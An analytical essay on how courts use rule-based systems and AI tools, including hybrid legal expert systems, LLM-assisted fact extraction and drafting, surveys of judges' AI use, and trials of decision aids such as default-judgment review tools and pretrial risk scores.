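Few studies give rules and learned models the same court task. Billi's doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability* (2025), uses both, but for different tasks. An expert system checks whether national law is compatible with EU law on the rights of suspects, while learned models extract legally relevant factors from judgments and classify the judgments. Billi concludes that expert systems are more transparent because they set out their reasoning step by step, and that learned models make a system easier to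 use. This is plausible, but Billi could not test the systems with a varied group of lawyers and citizens, so the claim that step-by-step reasoning improves users' understanding remains unproven.

A fair comparison of rules and learned models would have to include extracting facts from the case file. If researchers give the rules a correct list of facts and give the model a pile of letters, the rules have a large advantage. In a real registry, a clerk makes that list and sometimes gets it wrong, and those errors should count against the rules.

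### Small networks inside a written argument

Split-Up, an Australian system from the 1990s, is one of the best documented attempts to combine rules and neural networks. It predicted how the Family Court would divide a couple's property after a divorce, a decision in which the court has wide discretion. Written rules determined which property the court could distribute. Experts listed 94 factors relevant to the percentage each spouse would get. Stranieri and Zeleznikow had 103 cases, and they note that finding patterns among so many factors would normally take tens of thousands.

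They therefore broke the question into 35 smaller ones with only a few inputs each. One is the length of the marriage, estimated from the years the couple were married and the years they lived together unmarried. Another is what each spouse contributed in the past. The answer to that becomes an input to the final question, along with the couple's wealth and each spouse's future needs. Experts supplied rules for 15 questions, and neural networks learned to answer the other 20 from the cases.

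The explanations follow philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a claim rests on data and a further reason connects the two. A wife who asks why her contributions matter is shown the section of the statute that makes them relevant. If she asks why they lead to a particular percentage, she is told only that the network learned from suitable cases by a proven method. Zeleznikow and Stranieri (2013) state in *Split Up* that neural networks provide no explanation for their answers, so the reasoning remains opaque in 20 places.

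Each of these steps is at least small. If the final network has three inputs with five possible values each, there are only 125 combinations. A court could print them all and ask a judge to look for strange results, such as a spouse whose share falls when her contribution rises. The court could not do this with a network that reads the whole file.

Stranieri and Zeleznikow's evaluation of Split-Up was thin. Among other checks, they compared its predictions with those of eight lawyers on three cases. They consider the results good but admit that some were "quite at odds" with the lawyers' answers, most likely because there were so few training cases. They also removed past decisions that experts considered wrong, which they admit is subjective, so the networks learned from the experts' opinions as well as the judges' decisions.

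iTnews' *Fed Court turns to AI to predict asset split after relationship breakdown* describes a later Australian tool that also learns to suggest a percentage, from factors such as age, income and the length of the relationship. Litigants were not yet using it when the article appeared. A speaker quoted there says that it offers a "fairer and more just outcome" because it reflects what judges decide and registrars approve. That would make the outcome typical, but a typical division can still be unfair to a particular couple.

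### An LLM finds the facts and rules decide

With an LLM, a hybrid can start from the case file. In the debtor's case, the LLM would fill in the amount of the debt and the date of the notice, and the two rules would determine the outcome. The trace explains every step from those facts to the decision, but it does not show whether the facts are correct, and how the LLM arrived at them remains opaque. The risk of an error also grows with the number of facts. If the LLM gets each fact right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets every fact right in 90% of files when there are two facts, but in only 77% when there are five.

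If the LLM overlooks the posting record on page 12, the notice field stays empty and the program refuses the ban with the same trace as in File B, even though a notice is on record. The LLM should therefore be able to return "not found" as a separate answer that sends the file to a clerk. For the facts it finds, it can give the page number so the clerk can compare one date with one document.

### Rules decide and an LLM rewords the trace

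CrossJustice uses written rules to tell people suspected or accused of crimes which rights they have under EU and national law. The traces of its reasoning are program code, which most suspects can't read. In *Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (2023), Billi, Parenti and colleagues used GPT-4, then a leading model, to put these traces into everyday language, while leaving the legal reasoning to the rules. When GPT-4 had to compare laws directly from their text, the results were "extremely poor".

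In one example, Mario faces criminal charges in Poland and does not speak Polish. An EU directive gives him the right to a translation of essential documents, which include any document that charges him with a crime. GPT-4 identified the right correctly but misstated the reason for it. It wrote that Mario has "essential documents related to the charge", when the document is essential because it is itself the charge. GPT-4 explained the same fact correctly under the Polish statute, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Supplying the full text of the law did not help much.

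Billi and colleagues found no reliable way to make GPT-4 report every condition. Yet they conclude, more optimistically, that the method preserves the legal validity of the reasoning.

GPT-4 also made a mistake that the paper does not mention. According to the paper, the directive allows an oral translation instead of a written one, provided that the proceedings remain fair, so the provision can leave Mario without a written translation. GPT-4 told him that he had a right to oral translation, and in a later comparison with Polish law it treated this as an additional right that could give him more help.

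Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But Mario sees only the reworded version, so he can't notice an error in it. The fixed sentences in the Udine program for Italian criminal law read stiffly, but lawyers can check their wording once, in advance. A court that prefers an LLM's prose could print each line of the trace next to its reworded version, so that a lawyer could at least compare them.

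### Templates that limit what an LLM may write

*Decisões Judiciais Automatizadas* (Silva Filho, 2025), a student research report from the Brazilian university Insper, describes a method in which the LLM does not write the text of the order. A person tags an existing document to mark its structure and the parts that vary. The LLM reads the tagged document and writes a program that assembles new documents. The user fills in a form, and the program selects only from passages that people wrote, so the LLM cannot add an invented precedent to an order.

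The opaque step is writing the program, which happens once for each template instead of once for each case. A programmer can read the resulting code before anyone uses it. Billi used GPT-4o in a similar way, to turn an article of EU law into code. An error that nobody catches will recur whenever that part of the code applies, like a wrong rule in an expert system. For example, the code might produce orders that make the debtor pay costs even when he wins. If the form has three yes-or-no questions, there are eight possible orders and a clerk can read them all. With ten questions there are 1,024, and the court can only check a sample.

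Silva Filho found the system workable in an exploratory test with specialists in judicial decisions, but reported poor tagging and unusual cases as its main weaknesses. The case of the debtor whose notice was returned could be one of these. If nobody has written a passage about returned notices, the program has nothing to insert, and the judge has to write that part of the order herself.

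## How many judges use these tools, and for what?

Most surveys of judges cover LLMs and commercial research software rather than the expert systems and template tools that courts build for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), the survey with the best sample, found that more than 60% of the US federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only about 22% used one daily or weekly, and legal research was by far the most common purpose.

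### A random sample of federal judges

Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew about 29% of each group at random, 502 in all. In December 2025 they sent these judges a questionnaire designed to take five minutes, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7%. Only six of the 51 appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about appeals courts.

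In the main question, the researchers asked judges how often they used each of twelve tools at work, from ChatGPT to Westlaw's AI research. They classified each judge by the tool he or she used most often. On that measure, 22.4% used a tool daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never. Nearly a third of the judges counted in the "more than 60%" had therefore answered "rarely". The most widely used tools were Westlaw's AI research (38.4% of judges) and ChatGPT (28.6%), though no judge used ChatGPT daily.

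The researchers give a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way for a sample of this size, but that doesn't account for the 390 judges who never answered. The share of users among all 502 judges would be 14% if none of those 390 had used a listed tool, and 91% if all of them had. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on who chose to reply. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, while those who use it quietly may have preferred not to.

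The judges' answers also conflict. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of 110 judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just named an AI tool they used, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or use AI too seldom to count it. The questionnaire did not define AI, so some may also not have counted an AI feature in Westlaw. If these 15 judges are classed as non-users, the share of users falls from 62% to 48%.

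Judges reported that others in their chambers use AI for legal research more often than they do themselves (39.8% against 30.0%), but some wrote that they did not know whether their staff used it at all. A survey of judges could therefore easily miss AI use by staff, which matters because clerks write many drafts. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that two federal judges had to correct court documents containing nonexistent cases, which they attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI.

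### Surveys of other courts

Yvonne Campos, a Superior Court judge in San Diego, surveyed her own bench of 135 judges and one commissioner. She put the response rate at 10% to 12%, according to the Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026), which would be about 14 to 16 people. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that most of her colleagues were unwilling to discuss their AI use and that several had stopped using the tools after getting inaccurate information. There are too few replies for a percentage to mean much, but they are still informative.

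Some San Diego judges use CoCounsel, a legal product, or Microsoft's Copilot to write orders, summarise testimony or do research. Others put quick legal questions to Gemini or ChatGPT because CoCounsel can take ten minutes to answer. Campos hears up to 130 cases in a day, and ten minutes for each would take almost 22 hours. A heavy caseload can therefore lead judges to use general chatbots instead of legal products. Some judges use Claude to check the arithmetic in child support orders. California calculates child support largely by formula, so a small rule-based program could do the same calculation and show every step.

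LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports a much lower figure. In a survey of 443 judges and staff of state, county and municipal courts in March and April 2025, only 17% said their court used generative AI. The question was about the court, so a judge who consults ChatGPT on her own could truthfully answer no. The Thomson Reuters Institute ran the survey with a group linked to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), and Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and CoCounsel.

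Outside the United States, the most widely quoted figure comes from UNESCO, which surveyed its network of "judicial operators" at the end of 2023. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) summarises the results. Of 563 respondents in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools at work, half of them only monthly or once. The respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers, so the 44% figure does not describe judges alone. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, reports from the same survey that only 9% had received any training or guidance from their institution.

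Colombia has larger and somewhat newer surveys. In July 2024 the judiciary's governing council asked all judicial personnel whether they had used an AI tool to make their work easier or faster. Of the 3,152 who replied, over 8% of the workforce, 29% said yes. Gutiérrez and Peralta also surveyed people taking a 50-hour course on AI for courts. At the start, 34% of 1,391 respondents used AI for work, and at the end 56% of 824 did. The second questionnaire was voluntary and the researchers could not match the two sets of answers, so the rise may be partly because enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Still, the size of the increase suggests that many had not used the tools because nobody had shown them how.

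The Colombian respondents also used chatbots for riskier work than the American federal judges did. The most common use in the course surveys was searching for case law, at 59%, and ChatGPT was the tool respondents named most often. Over 80% of users relied on free versions. The federal judges mostly chose products connected to a legal database, which their courts can pay for. A free chatbot may have no such connection, so a Colombian clerk who uses one has to look up every citation elsewhere.

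Judges who avoid the tools give practical reasons. One federal judge let their clerks try CoCounsel, then banned AI for case research and decisions because the team thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Others had no access to approved tools. Another judge would consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations.

### From timelines to drafts

Judges who "use AI" may use it for very different tasks. The table below lists these uses in order, starting with those furthest from the judge's decision. The last column applies each use to the case of the debtor whose notice came back from his old address.

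| Use | Who reports it | What could go wrong for the debtor |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or summary of the file | Judges interviewed by Wu and surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues | The returned envelope is missing from the timeline. |
| Legal research | 30.0% of the federal judges | The tool finds a ruling that sending a notice is enough, but not the later one that overrules it. |
| Questions for a hearing | A federal judge in Texas | Nobody asks where the debtor was living. |
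| Draft after the judge has decided | Three judges interviewed by Wu | The draft gives reasons that the judge did not have. |
| Draft before the judge has decided | Kazakhstan's courts, for travel bans | The judge signs without opening the file. |

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge and a co-author of the federal survey, uploads the court filings before a hearing, gets a timeline that would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour to prepare, and reviews it. Summaries can also contain inventions. One respondent to the federal survey had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A judge can catch an invented witness by looking for the testimony, but when a summary omits something, such as an envelope, it gives her nothing to check.

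Judges use AI for different kinds of legal research. Some federal judges use it only to find a starting point on an unfamiliar subject, while Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks it for the controlling authorities on a question. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, has a tool analyse the law based on the parties' pleadings and assess whether the law supports them. A questionnaire would probably count all of these uses as research, but Patterson's question is close to the one the court has to decide.

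Rodriguez also has AI suggest questions for lawyers and identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. A judge can easily discard a poor question, but if she asks for weaknesses on only one side, that side will face a harder hearing, even if she reads every suggestion critically.

All three judges say that they decide first and then use AI to produce a draft, which they edit. Rodriguez uses AI this way only in areas of law he knows particularly well. The 13 judges interviewed in late 2025 for NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". These were early adopters describing their own conduct, and a judge who lets a chatbot decide is unlikely to say so in an interview.

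Deciding before asking for a draft is a sensible safeguard, but it is weaker than it sounds because judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons do not support the result. A judge who asks for a draft refusing the ban will get fluent reasons for refusing it, whether or not the case file contains good ones. She then has to notice the problem while editing, which is harder than noticing it while writing the text herself.

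In the federal survey, two judges used AI to draft documents filed in cases, five to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", but no question covered whether a draft came before or after the judge had decided. The clearest examples of drafting before a decision come from systems that courts have built for routine work. Kazakhstan's program prepares the travel ban before the judge has looked at the request, and SIGMA in São Paulo may rank templates for a clerk before the judge has read the appeal. Surveys about chatbots are therefore most likely to miss the use nearest to the decision.

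### Brazil's systems and their users

Brazil is probably the largest documented case. A 2025 count listed 140 AI systems in 62 courts and councils, while CEPEJ's entire public list has 176 tools, mostly from Europe. The Brazilian total alone does not show how many systems recommend documents, as SIGMA does, or draft decisions from the case file, as Assis does in Rio de Janeiro. A program that transcribes hearings would also be counted as one system.

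In a separate survey, which Gutiérrez and Peralta summarise, Brazil's National Council of Justice asked all active magistrates and judicial staff about generative AI in May and June 2024. About 9% of the magistrates (1,681 people) and 6% of the staff (16,844) replied. Roughly half of the reported use included general information searches. Only 15% of magistrates and 11% of staff reported using the tools to search for case law, although 70% of magistrates and 60% of staff thought the tools would help with it.

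Respondents cited lack of knowledge as the main obstacle (51.9%), ahead of distrust in the results (32.6%). More than 95% thought training would be appropriate. But these answers concern generative AI in general, so they do not show how many people use the courts' own 140 systems, some of which may be installed but mostly unused.

### Sentencing databases and compulsory searches

Courts had tools for finding comparable cases long before chatbots. A sentencing information system is a database that shows a judge what sentences other judges have imposed in similar cases, so that she can see the usual range. It does not draft text. Scotland, Canada and New South Wales developed such systems in the last decades of the twentieth century, with very different results.

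The Canadian project found few interested users. Anthony Doob, the criminologist who led it, concluded that judges generally did not want systematic information about how their colleagues sentenced comparable offenders. Scotland's system, which university researchers developed with High Court judges, also appears to have fallen out of use. The New South Wales system has lasted, perhaps partly because the state's Judicial Commission offers the sentencing statistics together with legislation, appeal judgments and practical guides for judges. A judge who opens the system to look up a statute can easily check the statistics too.

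Judges can also resist a recommendation when officials promote it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to a Pennsylvania tool that assesses an offender's risk of committing further crimes. The study draws on interviews with 15 of the 86 judges approached, as well as with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Interviews with 15 volunteers cannot show how common resistance is across the state, and the tool produces risk scores rather than recommending documents. Unlike a question about frequency, though, interviews about a particular tool can reveal why a judge sets its advice aside.

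2020 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to search for similar cases in several situations, such as when the law gives no clear rule or when a case goes to their court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. The judge must describe the search in the internal case report or file a separate search report.

A duty to search may make judges search more often without the results influencing their decisions. A judge could decide first, search afterward and report the cases that agree with her. She might also follow a similar case mainly to avoid explaining a departure from it. Researchers could learn a good deal by comparing the filed reports with the judgments, because a report can show both that the judge searched and what she found.

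### Accepted, edited or rejected

Surveys of judges seldom record what happens to a tool's output. Jaitley and colleagues report no question about how often judges accept it unchanged, edit it or discard it. Outside the United States too, CEPEJ notes that countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on the impact of their court tools. It also finds that courts often pursue technology for its own sake instead of starting from a clearly defined problem, which makes it harder to define a good result.

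The closest evidence comes from the Colombian course surveys, in which Gutiérrez and Peralta asked participants what they did with a chatbot's answers. Only 4% said they used the answers without checking or correcting them at the start of the course, and 1% at the end. Most either verified and corrected the answer before using it, or used it to understand the subject and then wrote their own text. The share who verified and corrected rose by 11 percentage points by the end of the course.

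The answers are encouraging, but the participants had just spent 50 hours learning about AI, including its risks, and knew which answer was expected. The question was also about general habits, so a clerk who checks nine answers out of ten would reasonably say that he verifies them, though the unchecked one could still end up in an order. Some participants may also say they verify answers when they confirm only that a cited judgment exists.

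Courts could get better figures from their own software. For each file, a template tool could log which document it recommended, which one the user chose, whether the user opened the evidence, and how the signed order differed from the draft. Suppose judges sign 900 of 1,000 recommended travel bans unchanged, edit 60 and reject 40. A review would best start with the 40 rejections, though it would also need to check a sample of the 900. If many of the rejections involve a notice that never reached the debtor, the rule that treats every sent notice as proper is probably wrong, and some of the 900 debtors may have lost their right to travel because of it.

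## Do recommendations make court decisions faster or better?

Two recent evaluations found that recommendations or automatic grouping made routine court work faster. One also found that accuracy improved, but its participants were law students. The best evidence on judges comes from studies of risk scores, and the main trial found no significant change in how often the judge's decisions were wrong.

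### A checklist for default judgments

If a debtor doesn't answer a claim, a court can give the creditor a default judgment without hearing the debtor's side. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each.

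Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe a tool that Stanford researchers designed with the court's judges and attorneys. The Default Assistant handles claims by debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender. It checks seven requirements from California law and court procedure:

- The creditor is not requesting more than it claimed in its complaint.
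- The complaint includes a contract or statement that shows the debtor agreed to the debt.
- Someone who knows the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt.
- The evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the creditor filed the claim within four years of it.
- The evidence supports the debtor's last known address.
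- The evidence shows which companies have owned the debt since the write-off.

The Default Assistant is a hybrid system. People wrote the list of requirements and divided each one into smaller questions, which an LLM, GPT-4.1, answers. A requirement fails if any of its parts fails. For each question, an embedding search retrieves four or ten pages from the file, which averages about 55 pages, and the LLM picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for these in the original documents, discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with text copied from the file. This largely prevents invented quotations, but the LLM can still misread quotations or miss them. The LLM then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and adds a short explanation with links to the quotes.

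The researchers also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less in 10%, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. A random sample of 92 requests included six with defects of the most serious kind, and the court had rejected none of those six. The research assistants who did the audit spent 14 minutes on a case and court staff spent four, so the assistants could be expected to find things the staff had missed. The audit's standard is also imperfect, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of three law students, and pairs of them agreed on the date of the last payment only 88% of the time.

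For the trial, 66 other law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the tool's recommendations. Those students were correct about 94% of the time on the average requirement, compared with 88% for the rest, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement.

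Over seven requirements, the tool saved students about a minute and a half per case. They still needed a little over four minutes, roughly what court staff already spend. The tool may therefore make reviews in Los Angeles more careful, but not faster.

The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact. Errors about the written-off balance fell by 62%, and errors about the last payment date by 47%. Accuracy in judging whether the creditor had requested too much rose only from 90% to 91%. But students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 for those without it, while wrongly flagging slightly more of the valid ones. This trade-off probably favors debtors. For defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, the number caught rose only from eight out of 11 to nine.

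On its own, the Default Assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some. To estimate the harm, Worledge and colleagues counted the wrong recommendations that students accepted in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. They found only a few for each requirement. Correct recommendations prevented more errors than wrong ones caused. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone. This suggests they were not simply copying it, although the difference is not statistically significant.

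None of the participants was a judge or a member of the court's staff. They were new to this work and used the tool in a single four-hour session, so the trial can't show how people use the tool after months in which it is nearly always right. Even the students without the tool had the researchers' checklist, which may have improved their accuracy and which the court does not normally use in that form. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study.

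### Batches of similar rulings in Fortaleza

In Fortaleza, Brazil, a central office of clerks prepares the documents that put judges' rulings into effect, such as summonses and attachment orders. A program called MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording before they reach a clerk. If ten rulings each require a summons in a debt case, the clerk can analyse them once and produce the ten summonses in a batch, filling in the names and addresses.

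*AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) compared 37 clerks who used MIDAS with 25 who did not, over about six weeks in 2025. The Inter-American Development Bank, which helps finance the court's modernisation, published the study, and one author is a clerk at the court. Clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day, an increase of 37%, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 19 documents.

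A computer script randomly selected which rulings to move from the batches to the comparison group, but the clerks were not randomly assigned. The comparison group also received 5,799 of the 6,479 urgent rulings, since these could not wait for a batch to form. Adjusting for urgency and type of ruling barely changed the result. Full use of MIDAS might produce a larger gain, because 22 of the 37 MIDAS clerks still did some of their work the old way.

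Clerks produced more documents with MIDAS, but non-urgent rulings took longer to be ready, with a median of six days with MIDAS and two days without it. The study does not establish why, though rulings may have had to wait until there were enough similar ones to form a batch. A court that cares about delay should measure the time until a document is ready as well as the number of documents each clerk produces.

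Pierri and colleagues did not measure quality. They argue that a badly formed batch costs time but does not affect anyone's rights, because the clerk remains in control. This seems too optimistic, since a summons starts the deadline for the defendant's reply. If one of ten similar rulings sets a different deadline and the clerk analyses the batch only once, the summons for that ruling may be wrong. Checking a random sample of finished documents would show how often this happens. The court now plans a statewide trial that will also include a tool to help judges draft decisions.

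### One judge and 1,891 cases

The most useful evidence on advising judges in real cases comes from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person must deposit money before release (cash bail) or can sign a promise to return (a signature bond). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, including age and criminal record, to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

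*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them. The judge could make two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who then offended, or demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended without it. Court records show only the first kind, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature bond.

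Random assignment makes a comparison possible all the same. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Because the groups differ only by chance, about the same number in each, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| | Signature bond, offended | Signature bond, no offence | Needless cash bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
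| Judge alone | 150 | 600 | N − 600 | N − 450 |
| Judge with advice | 140 | 610 | N − 610 | N − 470 |

Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. In this example, the advice prevents 20 errors.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, largely because the PSA recommended cash bail too often. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

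Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part. They also argue that seeing a score in only half the cases may change how a judge uses it. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore the scores, or learn patterns from them and apply these to the other cases. Either reaction would make decisions with and without scores look more similar, and could hide an effect the tool would have if the court used it in every case.

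### Why agreement does not prove reliance

The Dane County judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so the advice raised agreement by less than six percentage points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges "follow" the recommendations 70% of the time, which makes the advice sound far more influential than it was.

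The same problem affects any court that counts how many drafts its judges sign. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 orders on travel bans, and experts later establish that 960 drafts were right and 40 were wrong:

| | Judge signs the draft | Judge overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right draft | 950 correct orders, many of which the judge might have written anyway | 10 new errors |
| Wrong draft | 30 wrong orders | 10 mistakes caught |

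The judges signed 98% of the drafts, but their review did not reduce the number of wrong orders. It corrected ten mistakes and added ten new ones, leaving 40 final orders wrong, as many as if the judges had signed every draft without reading it.

Even this table doesn't measure reliance, because some of the 30 wrong orders might have been wrong without the program. The court also needs to know how judges decide similar files without a draft. If they get 25 of the 40 difficult files right on their own but only ten with drafts, the drafts have led to 15 more wrong orders. Suppose they also make 60 errors in the other 960 files without drafts and ten with them. The program then reduces total errors from 75 to 40, even though judges rely on it too much.

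Worledge and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a net gain in accuracy despite some over-reliance. A court might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it helps some people while harming others, such as the 15 debtors who would have received the right decision if their judge had never seen a draft.

### When judges override the advice

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify offenders whose risk was low enough for an alternative to prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges there also often overrode the tool's advice, and that its influence fell over time. Age, employment and marital status helped predict departures toward more lenient sentences. Race also predicted departures, but for Black offenders these led to longer sentences. The freedom to override may therefore let judges consider relevant circumstances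 or reintroduce bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate assumes that people who went to prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. This may be wrong, because judges could have imprisoned them for reasons that the score leaves out.

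Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges to find out which ones improve on an algorithm's advice when they override it. According to the review, some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, while the others gave weight to facts that only looked important.

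This makes the overall override rate a poor target for a court. Two judges might each reject 10% of their drafts, one to correct the tool's mistakes, such as missing that the notice never reached the debtor, and the other because she dislikes the wording.

A more accurate tool would not necessarily lead to better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which releasing people according to an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The algorithm made the decisions in that simulation, so part of any such gain may disappear when judges are free to ignore its advice.

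Before-and-after studies are somewhat more favourable to risk tools than the Dane County trial was. A meta-analysis of 22 such observational studies, also described in the review, found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias. A county that introduces a risk tool may also be changing its bail policy or its supervision of released people, and in a before-and-after comparison the effects of those changes can easily look like effects of the tool.

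### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation should help a judge tell good advice from bad. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight sitting US state judges who already used the PSA. The judges read about invented defendants, saw the tool's recommendation and made a decision. They then saw counterfactual explanations, each based on one changed fact about the defendant.

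At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. One thought the defendant's number of missed court dates had dropped from two to one. In a real courtroom, such a misunderstanding could put someone in jail because of a conviction that never happened. Once the judges understood the explanations, they generally ignored them, because they had to decide about the actual defendant. Four of the eight judges had received extra training in using the explanations, and they reacted the same way.

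One judge did see a use for them, and would start to question the tool if a single small change moved the recommendation several steps. The researchers had hoped for this reaction, but such a check tests the program more than it provides a reason for deciding the case. It is therefore better done by the people who check a court's software than by the judge hearing the case.

The interviews also show why judges' statements about how much they rely on recommendations need checking. Two judges who said they concentrated on the details of the case also said they deferred to the recommendation, one when the risk was very high or very low and the other for consistency. Another said that judges in a pilot programme had been asked to follow the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it, so agreement with the PSA in such a pilot would partly reflect compliance with that request.

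Yacoby and colleagues cite other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when its advice was wrong. In one, the participants were clinicians choosing antidepressants. A person who sees reasons may assume that the advice rests on careful work and check it less.

Explanations that point to evidence seem more promising. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation helped them verify the answer, and they designed the Default Assistant accordingly. But their trial doesn't show that the quotes caused the gain. Students saw either both the recommendations and the quotes or neither, so the recommendations alone might have produced much of it. A third group that saw only the recommendations would have settled this.

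Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of help with reading legal complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting relevant passages cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Unlike highlighting, a summary adds a second text that a careful reader has to compare with the original.

A court cannot tell from a satisfaction survey alone whether a tool helps people understand decisions. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a reading tool that links explanations to passages in Chinese judgments. The 16 participants, who had no legal training, finished faster than with an ordinary PDF and felt that they understood the decision better, but their scores on comprehension questions did not reliably differ. With so few people, the test could have missed a small improvement, but the participants'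 impressions were clearly more favourable than their scores.

### From risk scores to draft orders

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the field evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and that the declining influence of Virginia's tool should calm fears of automation bias. The first conclusion fairly describes the studies, but the second goes too far. The error rate can stay the same even if good advice helped in some cases and bad advice did harm in others. One judge in Wisconsin and one sentencing tool in Virginia are also a small basis for a general conclusion.

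Laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment described in the review, participants without legal expertise changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) studied 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including some judges, and found them more willing to use an algorithm's advice. When predicting reoffending, these participants gave more weight to an algorithm than to their peers or an experienced judge. For sentences, they used its advice about as much as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. Many nevertheless expressed distrust of algorithms.

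Those participants were deciding hypothetical cases, with no defendant present and no possible appeal. Using an algorithm's advice is also different from relying on it too much, since the advice may be good. Still, the experiments show that judges who say they distrust software may be influenced by it.

Judges will probably rely more on draft orders than on risk scores. A judge who rejects a draft may have to write a new order, whereas disagreeing with a score only requires choosing another option. At a bail hearing, the judge also has other information, and lawyers can argue against the score. In a routine debt case, the debtor may never appear, and the draft may be the only analysis of the file that the judge sees.

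On the other hand, a draft is easier to check against the file than a risk score is. The students in the Los Angeles trial caught most of the tool's mistakes, though they had time to look for them and were told to do so. The results for risk scores are therefore a weak guide to how often judges would sign a wrong draft. They do show that a recommendation does not automatically decide the case, and that a tool's accuracy has to be measured separately from that of the judge who uses it.

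*Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial of the PSA in Utah, in a setting closer to document review. Judges in four counties made their first decision about release in an online system, without a live hearing. They had the charges, the police statement and any criminal history they chose to look up, and the trial randomized whether they also saw the PSA. With no lawyers present, judges have fewer arguments to weigh against a recommendation. But these judges still had to choose the conditions of release themselves, without a draft order.

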